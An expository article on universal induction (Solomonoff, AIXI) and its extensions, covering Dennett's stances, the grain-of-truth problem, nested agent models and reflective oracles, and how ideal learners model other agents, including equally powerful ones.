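# Universal induction over agents: how ideal learners model other minds, and whether they favour hypotheses of design

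## Universal induction and three ways to explain behaviour

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of how an ideal learner, with unlimited time and memory, would predict its next observation from past ones. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and it is often called Solomonoff induction. The learner considers every hypothesis that it can write as a computer program, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and adjusts the weights as data come in. Philosophers discuss the theory as a possible answer to the problem of induction, which asks what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Computer scientists use it as a standard for judging real learning machines.

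Some of those programs reproduce the observations by simulating laws of nature. Others reproduce them as the choices of something with a goal and beliefs, and a few make an agent responsible for the whole world the learner observes. We don't yet know how much weight an ideal learner gives to hypotheses about agents, or whether it gives them more than they deserve. To state the question precisely, we need the rule by which the learner weighs hypotheses and an account of what it means to explain behaviour by a goal rather than a mechanism.

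### Programs as hypotheses

Universal induction represents the learner's observations as a string of zeros and ones, which can encode a camera image, a chess game or a table of star positions. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that any problem of inductive inference can be restated as predicting the next symbol in a sequence. A hypothesis is a program that takes any string so far and gives a probability for each possible next bit. For example, a strict law gives all the probability to one bit, while the hypothesis of a fair coin always gives half to each.

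Program length depends on the programming language, so the theory fixes a language at the start. It does this by choosing a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run every program that any computer can run. Write $K(\nu)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program on this machine that computes the hypothesis $\nu$. The universal prior, in the form that Hutter (2007) uses in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives each hypothesis the starting weight

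$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes an equivalent picture, in which the universal machine is fed random bits from a fair coin and we ask how likely its output is to begin with the observed data. A particular ten-bit program turns up on average once in 1,024 tries, and a particular twenty-bit program about once in a million.

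Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7. The obvious hypothesis is that these are the odd numbers, so 9 comes next. But the online tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* gives the formula $2n-1+(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$, which also yields 1, 3, 5, 7, and then 33. Both hypotheses fit the data perfectly, but the second takes more bits to write in any ordinary programming language, and that alone makes 9 the better prediction. The learner still keeps the second hypothesis, at a lower weight, in case the next number is 33.

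### Length plus surprise

After seeing data $x$, the learner updates by Bayes' rule: it multiplies each hypothesis's starting weight by the probability $\nu(x)$ which that hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales so that the results add up to one. The rule becomes easier to read in logarithms. Call the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to what happened its surprise, in bits. An event with probability one half costs one bit of surprise, an event with probability 1/1,024 costs ten, and a certainty costs nothing. Surprises add up from one observation to the next, because probabilities multiply. Apart from the rescaling, which is the same for every hypothesis, the updated weight of $\nu$ is then two to the power of minus

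$$K(\nu) - \log_2 \nu(x),$$

which is the hypothesis's length plus its accumulated surprise. The lowest total has the highest weight, and a difference of $d$ bits between two totals means odds of $2^d$ to one. Ten bits are about a thousand to one. Twenty bits are 1,048,576 to one.

Suppose a string of bits follows an intricate pattern, and the program for the pattern is 30 bits longer than the program for a fair coin. The coin hypothesis starts out about a billion times more probable. But it gives each observed bit a probability of one half, while the pattern hypothesis predicts each bit with certainty, so every observation shifts the odds towards the pattern by a factor of two, or one bit. The two hypotheses are equally probable after 30 observations, and after 50 the pattern is about a million times more probable. Small, steady gains add up in the same way. A hypothesis with 1,000 extra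 bits draws level if it saves a hundredth of a bit on each of 100,000 observations. An elaborate hypothesis, such as one with an agent in it, can therefore come to outweigh a simpler one.

### What the theory guarantees

For its own forecasts the learner uses the weighted average of all its hypotheses, $\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$. No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

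$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for every } \nu \text{ and every } x.$$

This is the dominance property, and most of the theory's favourable results follow from it. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total surprise exceeds that of any hypothesis on its list by at most the length of that hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff induction* that a bound of this type holds on every individual sequence, without assuming that any of the hypotheses is true.

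Assuming that some computable process $\mu$ generates the data also gives a bound on error. Hutter measures the error at each step by the squared differences between the square roots of the learner's probabilities and those of the true ones, and proves that the expected total over an infinite future is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For a deterministic sequence, the error at each step can be measured more simply as one minus the probability the learner gives the correct bit. If the shortest program for $\mu$ is 100 bits long, these errors sum to less than 70 over all time, so the learner can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 138 times.

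However, no computer can run the method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's learner avoids this problem only because no program computes its predictions, which causes a different problem when it has to predict another learner of the same power.

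Sterkenburg also doubts that the guarantees vindicate simplicity, because they come from dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight. Hutter answers that no other simply computable way of assigning weights improves the bound by more than a constant. Both points are correct, so the case for simplicity depends heavily on how large that constant is.

### The choice of universal machine

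Any universal machine can imitate any other if it is first given a translator, a program that interprets the other machine's language. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine therefore changes the length of every hypothesis by at most a constant $c$, roughly the length of the longer translator. Hutter considers this constant modest for natural machines. But a hypothesis's weight depends exponentially on its length, and according to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), changing the machine can change that weight by a factor of up to $4^c$. If $c$ were only 20 bits, far shorter than any real translator, the factor could be about a trillion.

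With enough data, the constant stops mattering for prediction, because differences in surprise can grow without limit while the translator's length is fixed. With little data, the constant may determine the predictions entirely. Sterkenburg explains that how much the choice of machines matters depends on whether they are chosen before or after the sequence. If two machines are fixed and the sequence grows, its complexities per symbol on the two machines converge. But if the machines are chosen after the sequence, the gap between its two complexities can be arbitrarily large. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) accept a strong form of this point in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, namely that a universal prior can distribute its weight in any way over sequences of any fixed finite length.

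More data cannot help a learner choose between two hypotheses that give the same probability to every observation, because Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. The odds stay at their prior value, which is set by the lengths of the hypotheses, and those lengths depend on the machine. The error bound doesn't help either, because it concerns only forecasts, and both hypotheses make the same ones. A set of physical laws and the same laws with the added claim that somebody chose them can form such a pair.

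Ebtekar and colleagues propose giving the universal machine access to a store of everything the learner already knows. A hypothesis then counts as short if a short program can build it from that store. Another method can outperform the learner only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the store lacks. This makes the choice of machine much less arbitrary, but it also makes simplicity depend on what the learner starts with. For example, a jealous rival would presumably have a short description given a store of novels and biographies, but might not given a store of particle physics.

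### From prediction to action

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, extends universal induction to an agent that acts. In each cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Its hypotheses are programs $q$ that take the actions as input and return observations and rewards, each with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length. With a universal machine $U$ and a lifetime of $m$ cycles, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* defines its choice in one line:

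$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

AIXI considers every possible future, weighs each by the programs that would produce it, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way. The choice of machine can do more lasting damage here than in pure prediction. A predictor with a bad prior still sees the data that correct it, but an agent with a bad prior may never take the action that would produce such data. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or the odds of each action, after any history. For any computable policy, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a universal prior under which AIXI sticks to that policy as long as the rewards it expects do not fall too close to zero.

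### Dennett's chess computer

The standard terms for the three ways to explain behaviour come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move.

One way to predict the machine's move is to start from its physical state and the laws of nature, and trace the input energy through the circuits until type strikes paper. Dennett calls this the physical stance, and thinks it would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. A player who knows the program can instead follow its instructions step by step. This is the design stance, which relies on each part doing its job, whatever the part is made of. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The remaining option was to ask which move would be most rational, given the goal of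 checkmate, the rules, and the information available to the machine. This is the intentional stance, and it treats the computer much as one would treat a human opponent.

Predictions from the three stances fail for different reasons. A design-stance prediction fails when a component burns out, and an intentional-stance prediction fails when the program works but is badly written. Only the physical stance can predict that a flooded machine will do nothing. Dennett counts the computer as an intentional system as long as ascribing beliefs to it lets the player predict its moves. He does not claim that it really has beliefs. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person may switch stances when the machine needs repair.

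### Two meanings of design

The word "design" in this scheme can mean only that a thing has a function, as when we say that a heart is for pumping blood, or it can also mean that somebody made the thing for that function. Dennett uses both senses, sometimes considering only what the parts are good for and sometimes describing engineers or "Mother Nature" as the designer. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, therefore split the design stance into a teleological design stance, which only assigns functions, and an intentional designer stance, which also attributes those functions to a rational agent.

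Their example of the first is a gas explosion. An investigator finds that a spark from an electrical switch functioned as the detonator, but nobody infers that an engineer built the switch to blow up the tank. Their example of the second comes from archaeology. Certain Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and would work as batteries, so someone arguing from function alone would conclude that they were batteries. A rival account, which cannot be stated without mentioning the makers, is that the vessels held sacred scrolls and that the makers used iron and copper because they believed these metals protected the scrolls from divine terror.

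Some philosophers reject this distinction. Jerry Fodor held that the concept of design, unlike that of mere order, requires a designer, and Matthew Ratcliffe argued that nobody could see nature as designed without first taking the intentional stance. Vermaas and colleagues reply that this is true of the intentional designer stance but not of the teleological one, and the switch seems to support them. They also rank the stances by how much each assumes. The intentional designer stance assumes the most, more even than the intentional stance, because it adds a second entity with its own goals and beliefs.

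A universal learner would need extra bits to describe that second entity. The added length is justified only if the designer makes the data less surprising, as the Babylonian makers might. The fact that an eye is good for seeing does not by itself justify adding a maker of eyes. A designer hypothesis, in which an agent chose the learner's own observations or the laws behind them, needs the most extra bits.

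### An agent without a body

Dennett says that we treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of what they are made of, and a program that predicts a chess computer's moves can do the same. A physical hypothesis about the computer contains laws of nature, a description of the circuits, and a rule for reading the moves off the simulation. An agent hypothesis contains the rules of chess, the goal of checkmate, something about what the computer knows, and a procedure for finding good moves. Because the agent hypothesis doesn't mention transistors, it would predict the same moves equally well if they came from a machine of brass gears or a clerk with a rulebook.

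Suppose a position has about thirty legal moves. Each move carries nearly five bits of surprise under a hypothesis that treats all legal moves alike, and one bit under an agent hypothesis that gives the actual move even odds. Over forty moves the difference is more than 150 bits, so the agent hypothesis can be 150 bits longer and still be the more probable of the two. If the computer keeps missing threats that lie five moves ahead, every blunder adds surprise under a hypothesis of perfect foresight, and a few more bits of program specifying that this player looks only four moves ahead may save more than they add.

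Dennett recommends the intentional stance because the physical calculation is hopelessly long. That reason does not apply to an ideal learner, because the universal prior does not penalise hypotheses for the amount of computation they need. A three-line program that searches every possible game of chess to the end counts as short, although no computer could finish running it. An agent hypothesis can therefore beat the physical one only by being shorter or by making the data less surprising. Dennett's later argument, that even a perfect physicist would miss something by ignoring goals, has to be restated in those terms.

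## An ordinary universal learner facing another learner

A universal learner treats an opponent's move like any other observation, and predicts it with the same list of programs that it uses for star positions. This works well as long as the opponent is computable, meaning that some program produces its moves. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, a program for a game and programs for the other players combine into a single program that simulates everything outside the learner. This combined program is on the learner's list, so the usual error bound applies.

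### Three programs for one opponent

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins the round if the sides agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Here the learner is the matcher, and its opponent always shows whichever side the learner has shown less often so far. At least three very different programs predict this opponent perfectly.

The most direct hypothesis about the opponent states its policy, which is to count the learner's heads and tails and output the rarer side. An agent hypothesis contains the payoffs and the belief that the learner will again show the side it has shown more often, and it searches the two possible moves for the one that wins. A physical hypothesis simulates the opponent's brain and hand.

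For this opponent the bare policy is probably the shortest, since the agent hypothesis has to do the same counting and then search. In chess the agent hypothesis is shorter, because the rules, the goal and a search procedure take up very little space, while a table with a reply to every position would be astronomically long. The programs also make different predictions when circumstances change. If the referee swaps the payoffs in round 100, an agent hypothesis that reads the payoffs from the observations predicts the new behaviour without any added code, whereas the bare policy needs an extra clause.

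Until something like that happens, the learner doesn't need to choose between treating its opponent as an agent, a rule or a body. Its forecast is a weighted sum, so the weights of programs that give the same probabilities add together. A universal learner can therefore predict an agent perfectly without its forecasts showing which of these ways it treats the agent.

### The opponent that does the opposite

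When a learner's opponent is an equally powerful learner, an agent hypothesis about the opponent has to include what the opponent believes about the first learner, and those beliefs depend on the first learner's own reasoning. As Wyeth and colleagues describe, if both players try to predict by running each other's programs, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and neither simulation ever finishes.

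Better programming cannot remove the difficulty, as Putnam's construction shows when applied to the universal learner itself. The construction is a diagonal argument, which builds something that differs from every item on a list. The learner gives probability $\xi(1\mid x)$ to the next bit being 1 after history $x$. The opponent $D$ is defined to output 1 if $\xi(1\mid x)$ is below one half and 0 otherwise.

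1. Assume that $D$ is among the learner's hypotheses, with a shortest program of $K(D)$ bits.
2. That hypothesis predicts every move of $D$ with certainty, so its surprise is zero. By the dominance property, the learner's total surprise can then never exceed $K(D)$ bits.
3. But each move of $D$ costs the learner at least one bit of surprise, because the learner gave it a probability of one half or less.
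4. After $K(D)+1$ moves the learner's surprise is greater than $K(D)$, which contradicts step 2. So $D$ is not among the hypotheses.

The list can leave $D$ out because no program computes the learner's predictions. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) traces this to hypotheses that run forever without producing their next bit. To handle them, the learner needs a halting oracle, an idealised device that determines whether any ordinary program will stop. If the hypotheses could use a halting oracle too, the learner would need a stronger one, because a halting oracle only works on programs that don't use one. The hypotheses would then lack this stronger oracle, so the same problem would recur.

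AIXI has the same gap, and the argument is simplest if AIXI lives forever and discounts later rewards at a fixed rate. Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. A slightly longer program could then run a world that pays a reward for every action except the one AIXI takes. This world would be among AIXI's hypotheses, and because it correctly predicts the unbroken run of zero rewards, its weight would never fall below its starting value. AIXI would come to expect almost no reward from its own plan but at least some fixed amount from doing anything else, so it would do something else, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore no program computes AIXI, and since all of AIXI's hypotheses are programs, none of them contains a copy of AIXI. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) describe the general pattern in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, writing that "a Bayesian agent usually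 needs to be more powerful than its environment".

The problem also arises with realistic computers. The research institute MIRI (2016) notes that two agents with similar resources cannot always predict each other perfectly, and Fallenstein and colleagues remark that one could build the contrary environment around a real predictor.

AIXI loses the guarantee that it will learn when its opponent is missing from the list, but the opponent may still be easy to predict. For example, two copies of AIXI that both gain by showing the same side might settle into showing heads every time, which a very short program can predict.

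### Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth

The same obstacle arises in game theory. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who play the same game against each other infinitely many times. Each player knows their own payoffs, has private beliefs about the opponents' strategies, updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer say that the beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player gives positive probability to the strategies the opponents are actually using. Under that condition, the players eventually predict the course of play accurately, and their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. They don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

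The prediction part of this result uses the same idea as dominance. The equilibrium part follows because players who respond optimally to nearly correct forecasts are responding almost optimally to each other.

The grain-of-truth condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Suppose each player has beliefs over a class of strategies and plays a best response to those beliefs. The opponent's beliefs contain a grain of truth only if that best response is also in the class. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large and interesting class that contains the best responses to beliefs over its own strategies.

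Some small classes of strategies contain a player's best response even when the player is unsure which strategy in the class the opponent is using. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For the repeated game, Leike and colleagues consider strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Against such an opponent, a player only has to choose when to start defecting, and each choice is a strategy in the class. But the class may no longer contain the best response if it also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In an example from MIRI, a player who thinks the opponent probably always defects, but might be playing tit-for-tat, may do best to defect until the opponent cooperates and then play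 tit-for-tat, which is not one of the strategies in the class.

The problem is worse in matching pennies. If the class contains only two strategies, always heads and always tails, a matcher who thinks heads slightly more likely does best by showing heads in the first round and, from then on, whichever side the opponent showed in that round. This plan is not in the class. If we add the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, a mismatcher who expects a copier does best by alternating heads and tails, which isn't in the class either.

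No list of deterministic strategies is enough, at least for players who care only about the current round. If each player gave positive probability to the other's true strategy, both would eventually predict the other's next coin with near certainty. The matcher would then show the side it predicted, and the mismatcher would show the opposite of the side it predicted. Only one of them can win each round, so the loser's prediction would be wrong, which contradicts the conclusion that both had learned to predict.

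In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players toss their coins fairly. A rational player is willing to toss only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. Wyeth and colleagues recount how Foster and Young used this to show that if small random amounts are added to the payoffs, exact ties have probability zero and the players almost surely fail to learn to predict each other. They also report a result by Nachbar that, in a wide range of repeated games, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions: it lets players learn to predict each other, is closed under simple changes such as renaming the actions, contains deterministic counterparts of its randomised strategies, and always offers a nearly best response.

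Very large classes cause other problems. A best response to a universal mixture over all computable strategies is in general not computable, for the same reason that AIXI isn't, so this class, which seems the natural choice for a universal learner, can leave out the learner's own best response. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive probability. The problem stayed open for more than twenty years, until researchers solved it by giving the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle.

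### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world it models. An obvious fix is to put actions and percepts (observations together with rewards) into one sequence and predict the whole sequence with the universal prior. The agent's choices would then fall under the same laws as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

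Joint AIXI still picks the action with the highest expected reward instead of drawing actions from its own predictions, so the history it helps to produce may match none of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their simple test world, the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit back as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the correct percepts falls to zero. The ordinary AIXI mixture cannot fail like this, because the short program "return the action" predicts every percept and keeps the total above a fixed positive number.

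In ordinary AIXI only percepts change a hypothesis's weight, but in joint AIXI the agent's actions change it too. A program can therefore gain weight by predicting the agent's latest action and then predict the next percept badly.

Some learning is still possible if the predictor is adjusted. Some programs produce output and then stop, so the universal prior's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than one. If the predictor rescales them to add up to one, the probability it gives to the correct next percept converges to one in any deterministic computable world, for any sequence of actions. This guarantee is weaker than ordinary AIXI's because it doesn't limit the total error. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether anything similar holds in worlds with chance. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the damaging actions itself, since those sequences are uncomputable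 and the proof relies on an adversary to supply them. The result does little to solve the problem of equals, because it covers only computable worlds, and a world containing a second joint AIXI may not be computable.

### Nesting beliefs to a fixed depth

A more practical approach is to cut the regress short. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and plans using probabilities for the rest. An ordinary POMDP treats other agents only as noise, but an interactive POMDP adds a model of the other agent to the hidden state, so the planner updates its beliefs about that agent as it would about anything else it cannot see.

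These models are either subintentional or intentional. A subintentional model predicts the other agent's moves without attributing goals to it. It might give every action the same probability, assume that each action has a fixed but unknown frequency, or describe a simple machine with a few internal states. An intentional model attributes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the other agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cite Dennett's intentional stance for this kind of model.

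The test case is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. Listening for a growl has a payoff of −1 and gives the correct side 85% of the time. When either player opens a door, the game resets the tiger's position at random, so two growls from the left are weaker evidence of where the tiger is if the other player may have opened a door between them. A planner that treats the other player as noise has to discount old growls at a fixed rate. A planner with an intentional model of the other player can estimate when that player had heard enough to open a door, and can check the estimate against the creak of the door.

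The nesting begins at level 0, where an agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent adds level-1 models, and so on. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes a recursive solution in which the planner solves the bottom level by standard methods and passes the answers up to the next level. With $M$ models at each level, an agent at level $l$ must solve on the order of $M^l$ planning problems, which is about a thousand when $M = 10$ and $l = 3$.

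A level-3 agent's intentional models stop at level 2, so it has no such model of another level-3 agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that their agents could fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent, and they relate this limit to self-reference. In games of finite length with finitely many models, each finite level is computable, so a universal learner's hypotheses include agents at every finite level. Going from level 3 to level 300 adds only the few bits needed to write the larger number. But the learner itself is not at any finite level, so these hypotheses still don't include a second universal learner.

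### Imitation, and why one's own actions are not evidence

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) constructs an agent with no built-in goal. Each of its hypotheses is a program that generates a complete interaction, including both the agent's actions and the world's responses. To act, the agent draws one program at random according to the current weights and does what that program would do next. It treats reward as another observation, which it may learn to pursue if its past experience fits that pattern.

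This design makes it dangerous for the agent to learn from its own behaviour. Suppose two programs make the same predictions about how the world responds, but one predicts that the agent will show heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the programs have equal weight, the agent shows heads half the time. If it happened to show heads and counted that as evidence, the odds would move to nine to one in favour of the first program, and the agent would show heads next time with a probability of 82%. A second heads would make the odds 81 to one, so the agent would soon be almost certain of the first program without any evidence from the world.

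Ortega therefore updates only on the observations. After actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$ and observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$, the weight of program $p$ is proportional to

$$w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(o_k \mid a_1o_1\ldots a_{k-1}o_{k-1}\,a_k),$$

where $w(p)$ is its prior weight and $\nu_p$ gives its probabilities. The program's probabilities for the agent's own actions don't appear in the product. Somebody else's actions do count, because they reach the agent as observations. This is how the agent can learn from a teacher.

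The main theorem concerns a stream of tasks in which a coin flip determines whether the world or the agent supplies each answer. For deterministic answers, the expected number of times the agent's answer differs from the one the world would have given is at most $-r\ln w(\mu)$. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the program that generates the world's side, and $r$ is the highest odds that the agent has to answer. With a 100-bit program and a fair coin, the expected number of mistakes is below 70 over an infinite future. If the agent has to answer nine times out of ten, the limit rises to about 624.

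The proof requires that, given what the agent has seen, the coin is independent of the hidden answer, and that the agent cannot tell in advance which way the coin fell. Suppose a beep preceded every task that the agent had to answer itself. All its demonstrations would then come from tasks without a beep, so a program that follows the teacher when there is no beep and does something else after one would fit the evidence perfectly. The agent's own answers after a beep could not correct this, because they don't count as evidence.

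Ortega also requires the world to be a single generator from the agent's list, not a mixture. A chess master who follows a fixed computable method meets this requirement, but the theorem does not cover a teacher who is learning from the pupil in the same way.

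## Learners whose hypotheses can contain their equals

An ordinary universal learner cannot have its equal among its hypotheses, because every hypothesis is a program and no program computes the learner's predictions. Giving the programs a device that supplies those predictions could lead to a contradiction, because a program could look up the learner's prediction and do the opposite. The same contradiction excludes such an opponent from the ordinary learner's hypotheses. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a device that avoids the contradiction by answering some questions at random.

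### The oracle's three answers

An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult during a calculation. Each query to a reflective oracle is about whether a program $T$, run on an input $x$, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a fraction $p$. $T$ may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. The oracle returns 1 if the probability is above $p$ and 0 if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may return either answer at random, with any odds.

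Suppose a program $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle then answers as if $T$ output 1 with some fixed probability $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5. Another program can find $q$ to any accuracy by repeated halving. It first tries $p=1/2$, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and after ten queries it has $q$ to within about a thousandth.

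The oracle's random answers remove the liar paradox. Consider a program that contains its own code, queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returned 1, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always returning 0 fails in the same way. The oracle must therefore return 0 and 1 with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the threshold at which the definition permits a random answer.

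A liar cannot avoid this by first checking for a tie, because repeated halving narrows the range that contains $q$ but never establishes that $q$ is exactly one half.

### Why such an oracle exists

Suitable odds for one liar are easy to find, but a single set of odds has to be right for infinitely many programs, which can consult the oracle about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such a set exists.

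Their proof starts with an arbitrary guess at the odds of the oracle's answer to every query and the output probability of every program, then revises it. A program's new output probability comes from running it for one step. If that step is a coin toss or a call to the oracle, the new probability is the average of the guessed probabilities of the two states that could follow. If the program stops, the new probability is 1 or 0. The new answer to a query is 1 if the guessed output probability is above the query's threshold, 0 if it is below, and any value from 0 to 1 if they are equal. A guess that counts as a revision of itself is a reflective oracle.

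We can draw the argument for the liar as a graph. Let $a$ be the probability that the oracle returns 1. The liar outputs 1 with probability $1-a$, which is a sloping line. The oracle's rule requires $a=1$ when that probability is above one half and $a=0$ when it is below. At exactly one half, the rule permits every value of $a$, so its graph includes a segment joining the two levels, and the sloping line crosses this segment at $a=1/2$. Without random answers, the segment would be a gap, and the line would pass through it. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a crossing for all programs at once. It requires that some revision always exists, that any average of two permitted revisions is also permitted, and that the graph has no gaps of this kind.

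Economists use Kakutani's theorem to prove that games have Nash equilibria, and these equilibria are closely related to reflective oracles. For a finite set of queries that refer only to one another and involve a limited number of calls, Fallenstein and colleagues build a game with one player for each query. In any equilibrium of this game, the probability that a player chooses 1 is a valid probability for the oracle to return 1 on that player's query.

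### Many oracles, none of them computable

The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding an oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can print an endless series of guesses that converge to the oracle's odds, although nobody can tell at any given moment how close the guesses are. At stage $k$, the program considers only the first $k$ queries and only odds that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and rejects any assignment of odds that the runs already contradict. It then looks for an acceptable way to extend a surviving assignment to stage $k+1$.

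A reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to calculate deterministically how likely the limit-computable oracle is to give each answer to a query about that same program. The program could then output the less likely bit with certainty, which would recreate the liar paradox.

Many oracles satisfy the definition. A program that runs forever on every input places no constraint on the oracle, so one oracle can assign it an output of 1 with certainty and another can assign it 0 or 1 with equal probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, some program can produce it when given a suitable reflective oracle. No single oracle works for every distribution, because there are more distributions than programs. But with any reflective oracle, programs can produce all the distributions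 that ordinary programs can compute.

The choice of oracle matters for a theory that weighs hypotheses by their length. A very short program that only loops can perfectly predict some uncomputable sequence if it has a suitable oracle, but is worthless with another. The choice of oracle is therefore arbitrary in much the same way as the choice of universal machine.

All the agents in a world also have to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify as a model of people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

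### Matching pennies again

Fallenstein and colleagues write an ideal agent as a single query. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected payoffs $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ between zero and one. Let $E$ be a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}.$$

This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle about $E$ with a threshold of one half and takes whichever action the oracle returns. At a tie the oracle may answer randomly, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

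In matching pennies, let the winner of a round receive 1 and the loser 0, and let action 1 mean heads. Suppose the mismatcher shows heads with probability $q$. The matcher then wins with probability $q$ by showing heads and $1-q$ by showing tails, so the formula simplifies to $q$, and the matcher shows heads if the mismatcher shows heads more than half the time. By the same calculation, the mismatcher shows heads if the matcher shows tails more than half the time.

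Suppose the matcher showed heads more than half the time. The mismatcher would then always show tails, so the matcher would always show tails too, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming less than half leads to a similar contradiction, so the matcher shows heads exactly half the time. The mismatcher must do the same, because otherwise the matcher would always show one side. Neither agent's code contains a coin toss, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

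Agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. The oracle determines which equilibrium they play, and so whether they coordinate. If both players gain by showing the same side of a coin, one oracle makes them both show heads, another makes them both show tails, and a third makes them toss fair coins, so that they fail to match half the time.

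Here the description of the game is a program for a world, and the agents are ordinary parts of that world. Textbook game theory instead starts from a list of players.

### A universal prior on its own list

In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor built a universal learner from this by replacing the ordinary programs on Solomonoff's list with programs that can consult a reflective oracle. They designed it to reason about worlds containing equally powerful reasoners. Each hypothesis $T$ takes the observations so far, $x$, and gives a probability $\bar\lambda_T(b\mid x)$ that the next bit is $b$. The bar means that the oracle has filled in a value wherever $T$ might run forever. Multiplying these probabilities gives $\bar\lambda_T(x)$, the probability of the whole string.

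The learner's forecasts should come from the weighted average $\sum_T 2^{-K(T)}\,\bar\lambda_T(x)$. For the learner to be on its own list of hypotheses, some program with access to the oracle must produce those forecasts. If the weights were computable and added up to one, the program could draw a hypothesis at random according to the weights, test whether its output reproduced the history, and repeat until one did. But the weights of the universal prior add up to less than one, and a computer can only approximate them from below.

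Wyeth and colleagues handle such weights with a program $Q$ that refers to itself. To find the probability of the next bit, $Q$ has to divide by the probability of the history so far, which it cannot calculate directly. It therefore uses the oracle to look up the probability that $Q$ itself gave to that history:

$$\lambda_Q(b\mid x)=\sum_T 2^{-K(T)}\,\frac{\bar\lambda_T(x)}{\bar\lambda_Q(x)}\,\bar\lambda_T(b\mid x).$$

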